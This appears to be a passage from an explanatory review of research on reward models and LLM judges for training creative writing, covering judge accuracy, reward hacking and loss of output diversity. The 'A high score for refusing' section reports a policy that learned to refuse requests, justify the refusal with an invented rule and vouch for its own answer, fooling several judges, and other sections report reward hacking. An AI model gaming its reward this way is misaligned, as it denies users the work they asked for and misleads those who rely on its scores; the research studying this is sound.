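*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n selection, no judge can do better than one that ranks every draft correctly. In reinforcement learning, the distance between scores can matter too.

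Suppose readers would rate the four metaphors for forgetting 2 (fog), 2 (thief), 5 (librarian) and 1 (purple seventeen). One judge scores them 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9, which is a perfect ranking. The judge from the earlier example scores them 2, 2, 5 and 3, so it wrongly places the purple seventeen above the clichés. The earlier approximation for the start of training amounts to

change in average quality ≈ (covariance of the judge's score and quality) / *c*

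where *c* again limits how far the policy moves. If the policy starts by writing the fog and the thief 40% of the time each and the other two 10% each, the covariance is 0.04 for the perfect judge and 0.72 for the flawed one. The flawed judge therefore improves the policy 18 times as fast at first.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They derive a lower bound on the training time needed to raise quality by a given amount, and this bound grows as the variance of the judge's scores shrinks. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes the bound ten times as large, however accurate the judge is.

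The researchers also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on general prompts with each of six reward models, and used another reward model to measure quality. One of the six ranked every answer correctly but gave them all similar scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is largely due to the one model that the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and they don't claim that accuracy is harmful in general. With longer training, inaccurate models are more likely to cause reward hacking.

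The same experiment shows why it matters which texts an accuracy test uses. A reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs written by other models, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. One trained on the policy's own answers was right on 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained only on other models' answers tended to be poor trainers. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of text may help explain why the LitBench judge's skill carried over only weakly to machine-written stories.

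Small score gaps should matter less under GRPO, which rescales each group's scores. Dividing each covariance above by the standard deviation of that judge's scores gives 0.89 for the perfect judge and 0.79 for the flawed one, so the perfect judge is ahead again. DPO ignores the size of the gap. Two experiments from 2026 used these methods and still found that a judge's accuracy poorly predicted how well it trained a model, so their results probably have another explanation.

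### Two experiments with opposite winners

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follow the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to study over-optimisation. Small judges are trained on labels from a large reference judge. The small judges are then used to train policies, which the reference judge grades.

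Both experiments compare direct judges, which give only a verdict or score, with reasoning judges, which first write out their thinking.

| | *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General instructions |
| Reference judge | Qwen3-32B trained on LitBench's Reddit votes, answers directly | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first |
| Training judges | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters |
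| How reasoning judges learned | GRPO, rewarded for correct verdicts | Imitating the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO |
| Policy training | Online DPO | GRPO |
| Better trainers, according to the reference judge | Direct judges | Reasoning judges |

The first experiment rewarded stories that Reddit readers would probably upvote, and the second rewarded responses that followed the instruction and were helpful, accurate and harmless, so neither rewarded creativity itself.

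### Online DPO with story judges

Online DPO replaces the fixed set of pairs with new ones that the current policy generates and the judge labels during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several versions, including one in which a language model does the labeling.

In the LitBench experiment, the policy writes two stories for each prompt and the judge compares them in both orders. If the judge picks the same story both times, that story becomes the chosen answer and the other becomes the rejected one. If it picks whichever story came first each time, the program discards the pair. DPO then trains the policy on the remaining pairs, and the updated policy writes new pairs for the next step. Once the policy has learned to write about the librarian, it will soon produce pairs in which both metaphors are about librarians, and the judge will have to choose between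 them.

On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judges did at every model size. In the original LitBench results, by contrast, writing out reasons lowered accuracy. The training method may explain the difference. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 64.7% when trained to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, but 83.2% when trained with GRPO.

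The researchers then rated the policies at many points during training, using Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows each policy's highest rating.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the policy trained by the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
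| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 67%. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero.

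These intervals are probably too narrow because they account for the limited number of comparisons but not for variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per type of judge. The rows also aren't fully independent. Four of them use 4-billion-parameter judges, apparently the same two each time, so a quirk in one of those judges could affect half the table.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run, the reference judge's rating of the policy fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating kept rising.

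### When more judge training stops helping

The researchers also saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs after 250 steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This comparison is useful because both versions reason in the same way and come from the same training run. But it is a single comparison reported without an uncertainty interval, so the result could be due to chance.

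Training the judge still helped. In a separate comparison, policies peaked at 476 when trained with an untrained 4-billion-parameter direct judge and at 961 when trained with its fine-tuned version. With the reasoning judge, training the judge raised the policy's peak from 542 to 803, but that policy then declined and finished close to the one trained with the untrained judge. Accuracy therefore seems more useful for rejecting bad judges than for choosing between good ones.

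Larger direct judges led to higher peak ratings, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 when trained with direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, with the policy peaking at 1,507 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

Across all the runs with direct judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points in the average of a run's five highest ratings, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. These estimates are rough because the researchers fitted six numbers to only 16 results. A larger judge adds cost only during training, whereas a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it, so a developer who expects many users might reasonably choose the larger judge despite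 its smaller gain.

### A second opinion on the stories

All these ratings come from one reference judge, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs. So a different model, Qwen3-235B, also compared the peak outputs of policies trained by direct and reasoning judges. It rated the stories on originality, writing quality and other criteria, and was not told which policy had written which story.

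It preferred the policy trained by the direct judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. The count was 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The researchers call the check inconclusive because the result is consistent with a moderate advantage for either side.

Winning only 42 of 80 comparisons suggests that the advantage is smaller than the reference judge's ratings imply. The leads of 135 and 269 points in these two settings correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins in 80 overall. The direct judges may therefore have been better at training policies to write stories that this reference judge rates highly, without making the stories much better by another standard. In one setting, the policy trained by the direct judge began nearly all its outputs with the same line.

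### Where reasoning judges came out ahead

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b to score answers to general instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. They trained small judges to predict those scores, then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed data (100 is perfect) and how the reference judge's scores for the policies changed.

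| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, GRPO only | 86.0 | Showed reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, GRPO only | 85.1 | Showed reward hacking |
| Direct, 14 billion | 87.8 | Showed reward hacking |
| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed reward hacking |

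The judge with the highest agreement in this table was a poor trainer. It used rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each instruction, but policies still learned to produce answers that it scored highly and the reference judge scored badly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but training with them led to opposite results.

Larger direct judges raised the peak and delayed the hacking, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths. In the LitBench experiment, lowering β in the DPO loss, which loosens the restraint on the policy, raised the policy's peak rating from under 400 at the largest β to over 1,100 at the smallest.

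The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate short, medium or long reasoning, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens respectively. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with the medium-reasoning judge. Policies trained with the long-reasoning judge performed best on average.

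### A high score for refusing

The reference judge's scores for the policies trained by the best reasoning judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 outputs from a policy that had started as Llama 3.1 8B. In every one, the policy had learned to refuse the request, justify the refusal with an invented rule and vouch for its own answer.

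The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, with an interval of 87.2% to 91.3%. This placed the policy, a small model from 2024, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), even though it presumably would not have written a story when asked for one.

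The reference judge's instructions already included a rule to mark down any text crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this specific trick, but the judge still didn't detect it.

The gain in the reference judge's scores is therefore not evidence of better answers, at least for this policy. The other two policies didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their starting models explain the difference. The result with direct judges may even be safer for a developer, because the reference judge could still recognise the bad outputs and its falling scores gave a warning, while no automated score did so with the best reasoning judges.

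### Why the rankings differ

The best-supported explanation is how the reasoning judges learned. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning judges trained policies well, by the reference judge's standard, only if they had first imitated that judge's reasoning. The LitBench reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, because their reference judge doesn't write reasoning to imitate. They resemble the GRPO-only judges in the table, which also allowed reward hacking. This explains why the LitBench reasoning judges had no advantage, but not why the direct judges beat them.

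Other studies suggest that a judge trained on verdicts can be right for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models comparing two texts often pick the right one while writing a flawed critique, whereas models solving mathematics problems rarely reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a judge that reasons badly will still pick the right one about half the time.

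*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with adverts limited to 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the response that human experts preferred. o3 identified that the other response exceeded the limit, while o3-mini credited the preferred response for its emoji and for claiming to be under 100 characters. A policy trained with o3-mini as the judge could easily learn to add emoji and make that claim.

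Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplied the correctness of the verdict by how well the reasons matched those of human experts. Training a policy with such a judge raised the policy's creative-writing result on Arena-Hard by 7%. This is encouraging, but people would need to check the gain, because a policy that refused requests scored 89.6% on the same benchmark.

A second explanation is that the training and reference judges may share preferences. In each experiment, the more successful training judges worked in the same way as the reference judge that graded the result. LitBench suggests that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on its original model's preferences when it sees unfamiliar text. If direct answering brings out similar preferences in both judges, the policy would score well partly for that reason. LitBench doesn't test this, but one test it proposes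 is to compare the reference judge with its own untrained version on stories from early and late in training.

Something similar may have happened with gpt-oss-120b. A small judge that imitates its reasoning may also copy its blind spots, and answers that fool the small judge would then probably fool the large one too. Liu and colleagues didn't test this either, and it can't fully explain the result, because the trick also fooled GPT-4.1. Having each experiment's reference judge grade the other experiment's policies would be a direct check of both cases.

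The experiments also used different data and training algorithms, and neither study isolates their effects. Pairwise judging doesn't explain the reversal by itself. Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges, which give the same kind of verdict as the LitBench judges, and the reasoning version again did better. But they trained the policy with GRPO, so LitBench's use of online DPO could be part of the reason. Training length could also matter. The rapid rise in Liu and colleagues' scores began after at least 700 steps, while the main LitBench ratings stop at about step 460. The steps aren't equivalent because the batch sizes differed, but a longer LitBench run might have produced a different winner.

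Two judges that make the same number of mistakes can do different amounts of harm. LitBench shows that a reversed label changes the DPO update by an amount that depends on the pair. Confusing two nearly identical librarian metaphors probably does little damage, whereas preferring the purple seventeen to the thief teaches the policy to write nonsense. The program discards pairs when the judge's verdict changes with their order, which also affects training. LitBench didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

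### Choosing a judge for training

A developer can first eliminate weak judges with a fixed test, then test the rest on drafts from the policy it plans to train. Razin and colleagues found that different reward models worked best for different policies, so a judge that trained one policy well may not suit another. Short training runs with several judges, or several saved versions of one judge, would give more direct evidence of which judge trains best. The grader for those runs should differ from the training judges in both model family and method.

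Another drawback of long reasoning is the compute it requires. The small GRPO run described earlier needed 256,000 scores. At 982 tokens of reasoning per score, the judge would generate about 250 million tokens, while a direct judge would generate little more than the scores. Liu and colleagues used as many processors for their reasoning judges as for training the policy.

People didn't grade the policies in either experiment, although a basic check would take little work compared with the experiments themselves. The LitBench reference judge gave the policy trained by the direct judge an average lead of 126 points. If readers agreed, they would prefer that policy's stories about 67% of the time. A hundred independent comparisons would estimate that share to within about nine percentage points, enough to distinguish it from an even split. Reading a handful of outputs would be enough to check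 Liu and colleagues' refusing policy.

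## Does training on a judge make outputs more alike?

Reading several outputs side by side can reveal that they are all alike. A pointwise judge can't detect this because it receives one text at a time, so it gives the thousandth metaphor about a librarian the same score of 5 as the first. A pairwise judge receives two texts but only has to choose the better one.

GRPO compares the scores of several drafts but not their content. If every draft in a group is about the librarian and scores 5, the tie stops training on that group, but nothing trains the policy to return to other ideas.

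### How a small preference takes over

The derivation of DPO included a formula for the policy that best balances reward against KL divergence. Written in full, with β as the strength of the KL penalty, the probability of each text *y* is

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *p*₀ is again the starting model's probability, and *Z* is the sum of *p*₀ × exp(reward/β) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

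Suppose a model is equally likely to produce any of ten premises for a ghost story, and the judge scores one of them 0.1 higher than the other nine.

| β | exp(0.1/β) | Share of stories with the favourite premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |

With β = 0.02, the average score rises by only 0.084 points, but the chance that two stories share a premise rises from 10% to 89%. The favourite premise scores just 0.1 points higher than the others, a difference in quality that readers might not notice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would choose it over another premise only 52.5% of the time.

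The formula describes the result of training for long enough, so a run that stops early will narrow the outputs less. It also predicts that texts with equal scores will stay in their original proportions. If the starting model used one of two premises with equal scores nine times as often as the other, the trained model will too. A KL penalty can therefore slow the loss of variety, but it can't add variety the starting model lacks.

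### Narrowing during training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports an extreme case, in which a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a direct judge of the same size. At the point in training where the reference judge rated the policy highest, 94% of its stories shared the same opening line. The experiment used β = 0.02 by default, but the match with the 94% in the table is a coincidence, because the share in the example depends on the number of premises and the score gap, both invented.

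The policy trained with the corresponding reasoning judge repeated fewer lines, but outputs became more alike in style with both kinds of judge. The researchers don't report how often the policy repeated lines before training, so we can't tell how much of the repetition the training caused.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama chat models with GRPO on 10,000 general prompts. The reward model scored the general quality of one answer at a time. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, the 8-billion-parameter model's count fell from 5.28 before training to 2.08 after, and the 70-billion-parameter model's count fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

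The drop in the variety of ideas barely showed up in a measure based on wording. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 93.9% to 92.8% for the smaller model and rose from 91.7% to 94.6% for the larger one. A developer who only checks for repeated phrases could easily miss that the model is producing fewer distinct ideas.

### Narrowing that was already there

The larger Llama model gave only 2.95 different answers before this training began. Chat models have already been through several rounds of post-training, so a model may have lost much of its variety before it is trained on a creativity judge.

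Matthews and Hamilton (2026) measured this in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 poetic forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 subjects and had language models write 70,680 prompts for these combinations. Sixteen open-weight chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then wrote about 1.13 million poems from the prompts.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to certain models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

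The models were capable of more varied rhymes than they usually produced. Each used at least 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other, but the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. Part of that gap is probably because each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs. The range of rhymes is still useful for training, because reinforcement learning can only reward an unusual rhyme or idea if the policy sometimes produces it.

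Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished chat models, so their results can't show which stage of training narrowed the poems or whether a judge contributed. Their 16 models did include some from the Qwen3 family, which is often the starting point for judge-based training and was the source of the policies in the scaling study. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models had the highest word overlap between poems, so some of the sameness in the policies' outputs may predate that training. The training probably still added a good deal, because a single opening line appeared in 94% of stories, compared with 16.8% for "in twilight's hush" in the poems. That gap is large even allowing for the differences between poems and stories.

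The best way to separate these causes is to compare one model before and after each training stage. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) does this for fiction, following one model family from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It also cites Kirk and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety compared with SFT.

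### Giving unusual examples more weight

One remedy is to change how much each preference pair counts in DPO. In 2025, Chung and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for creative writing, which adds a deviation term to the DPO objective. CrPO similarly uses a diversity weight that depends on how far a chosen answer is from the others for the same prompt.

Suppose a prompt has four chosen answers. Three are about librarians and have a distance of 0 from one another, and the fourth is about a tide and has a distance of 1 from each of the others. The average distance from the other answers is 1/3 for each librarian answer and 1 for the tide answer. If training weights answers by this average, the tide answer counts as much as the three librarian answers together. This only works if the data already contain an answer that differs from the rest.

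DivPO, another version of DPO, instead changes which answers are paired. It chooses the most unusual high-quality answer and rejects the least unusual of the remaining answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups of texts instead of single texts, so that a preference can reflect variety within a group. In a test on fiction with Llama 3 8B, this method gave clearly better writing quality than ordinary DPO.

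### Multiplying quality by variety

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, builds variety into the reward for reinforcement learning. A classifier decides whether two answers to a prompt mean the same thing, and the reward is

reward = quality × share of the other answers in the group that differ in meaning

In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

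This reward falls as an idea becomes more common, which prevents the takeover in the ghost story example. Suppose nine premises score 5.0 and the favourite scores 5.1. Ignoring the KL penalty and assuming large groups, training settles when every premise earns the same reward:

5.1 × (1 − favourite's share) = 5.0 × (1 − share of each other premise)

The favourite's share is then 11.6%, instead of the 94% that the KL formula gave with β = 0.02.

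The table shows the results on NoveltyBench and on the creative-writing part of EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers.

| Model | Different answers | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 5.28 | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 2.95 | 737 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.31 | 1,261 |
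| DARLING | 4.26 | 1,531 |

DivPO kept most of the smaller model's variety but hardly improved its writing. DARLING scored best on both measures, so it showed no loss of quality in these tests. Li and colleagues suggest that variety helps the policy explore and so find better answers.

The gains in variety are somewhat less impressive than they look, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human-labelled data as NoveltyBench's grading classifier. The creative-writing ratings don't have this problem, but they come from a model, and the training reward measured general quality instead of creativity. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the variety term may not explain the whole gain.

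One published example suggests a drawback that these scores don't measure. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need to hear the model's whole thought process. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four answers, but it justified each choice at length despite the user's request.

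### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a larger language model to sort a group of solutions by their overall strategy. They then calculate the usual GRPO advantage and divide it by a power of the number of solutions that share the strategy:

new advantage = advantage / (number with the same strategy)^α

With α = 0, this is ordinary GRPO. With α = 1, four solutions that use the same strategy split the credit that one of them would get alone.

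The difference from DARLING matters for writing. For example, seven of eight stories might share a premise and score 5.1, while the eighth has a different premise and scores 5.0.

| Method | Advantage of each of the seven | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Rare strategies, α = 1 | 0.05 | −2.65 |
| DARLING | −0.53 | 3.74 |

Hu and colleagues' method reduces the reward for repeating the favourite, but it still penalises the eighth story in full because its score is below average. A full penalty makes sense in mathematics, where a below-average solution is usually wrong. In fiction, it would also fall on an original story that scores only slightly below average.

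DARLING, by contrast, strongly reinforces the eighth story. It would do so even if that story scored only 2, because the adjustment reduces the score of each of the other seven to 5.1/7 = 0.73. An unusual text can therefore benefit even with a mediocre score, so a judge that gives the seventeen purple texts a 3 could cause trouble here too.

The published results for rewarding rare strategies come only from mathematics, physics and medicine, so nobody has shown that it helps with stories or poems. On competition mathematics, Hu and colleagues measured how often at least one of a model's attempts was correct, averaged over limits of 1 to 64 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary GRPO and 0.160 after training that rewarded rare strategies. Ordinary GRPO made extra attempts less useful, as we would expect if the attempts had become more alike.

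### Starting with a more varied model

Another approach is to restore variety before reinforcement learning begins. Raw models write more varied text than chat models but follow instructions less well, and *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) makes use of this difference.

The researchers first combine the raw model and the chat model. A program checks how uncertain each next token is, then has the raw model choose it if many options are plausible, or the chat model if the choice is fairly clear or the token is punctuation. The researchers use this method to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts, and put markers around the passages that came from the raw model. They then fine-tune the chat model on these 12,000 answers. It learns when to switch to a freer style, inserting the markers itself, and no longer needs the raw model.

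The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a CrPO model, which gives a separate test of training that weights DPO pairs for creativity.

| Model | Difference in meaning | Difference in plot | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| CrPO | 0.350 | 0.514 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Same training data without markers | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
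| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

GPT-5 mini measured how much two stories differ in plot by representing each as a network of characters, places and events, then estimating how much of one network would have to change to produce the other. It also graded coherence and relevance. The writing-quality score comes from the judge that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on professional edits.

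In Sahu and colleagues' own table, relevance to the prompt and coherence fell for all five models they trained, although they describe the gain in variety as coming without a loss of quality. Relevance fell by an average of 0.54 points on the five-point scale. The writing-quality score rose for four models but fell from 7.39 to 6.32 for the largest Qwen3 model. Relevance fell even more when CrPO was used on Llama, but CrPO's training data consisted of short answers to psychological tests, which may explain the drop better than its weights do.

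Three annotators compared sets of five short stories from the Llama chat model and from CreativeInstruct. They found the CreativeInstruct set more creative 70.3% of the time and more diverse 57.4% of the time. With only 50 prompts, the diversity result could be due to chance. The annotators agreed so little about quality that the researchers left those judgments out. We therefore don't know whether people would have noticed the loss of relevance.

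The researchers also tried reinforcement learning from this more varied starting point, but only for mathematics. After the same GRPO training, a Qwen3 8B model prepared with CreativeInstruct solved 47.8% of mathematics competition problems, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary chat model. It is not known whether the extra variety would survive training against a creativity judge. The KL formula suggests it might not, since ten equally likely premises are already a varied start.

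*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts even earlier, by continuing the pre-training of a base model on varied creative writing before applying reinforcement learning. The rationale is that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already write.

### Which objectives lose variety?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, 2026) analyse the problem mathematically for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Their "diversity decay theorem" describes how three training methods with little or no reward for variety affect different correct answers.

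- STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct answers, ends with a single winner. An answer that starts slightly ahead appears more often in the training data, which puts it further ahead.
- GRPO gives all correct answers the same reward, so on average their proportions stay the same. But each batch is a random sample, and nothing corrects the resulting drift, so a few answers eventually dominate by luck.
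- DPO makes the preferred answers equally likely, but without regard to their meaning. Ten rewordings of one idea count as ten different answers.

The theorem covers only these methods, and the result for GRPO depends on correct answers getting equal rewards. A creativity judge gives different scores to acceptable stories, so the highest-scoring story can come to dominate the outputs even without drift. The result for DPO also differs from the KL formula, which keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions. The two match if the starting model gives the answers equal probability.

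To prevent the loss, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add two terms to the objective:

average reward + *a* × entropy − *b* × average similarity − β × KL divergence

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts. Average similarity is how alike two texts from the policy are on average, by a measure the developer chooses. Rewording the same story can raise entropy, so the similarity term is needed to encourage different ideas.

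They prove that training with this objective always reaches the same policy, wherever it starts, and that no text's probability falls to zero. The proof assumes a finite set of possible texts, bounded rewards, a positive starting probability for every text, a similarity measure that meets certain conditions, and some weight on entropy. It also treats training as a smooth process that can adjust each text's probability separately. Real training updates a network's shared weights from small random batches, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

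Even under these assumptions, the guarantee doesn't ensure much variety. The KL formula also gives a single best policy in which every premise remains possible, yet that policy wrote about the favourite 94% of the time. The amount of variety depends on the weights. Suppose two ghost stories have a similarity of 1 if they share a premise and 0 if they don't, with *a* = 0 and β = 0.02 as before. The favourite's share falls from 94% to 56% when *b* = 0.05, and to 18% when *b* = 0.5.

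The added terms can also lower quality. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and only the entropy term is active, each wrong answer ends up exp(−1/*a*) times as likely as a correct one. That is about 0.00005 with *a* = 0.1 but 0.14 with *a* = 0.5, and there are usually far more wrong answers than correct ones. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore recommend relying on the similarity term and applying it only to correct answers, so that the policy isn't rewarded for producing different wrong answers. A story has no correct answer to check against, so a developer would have to use the judge's score as a pass mark, and any nonsense that scored above it would count as variety.
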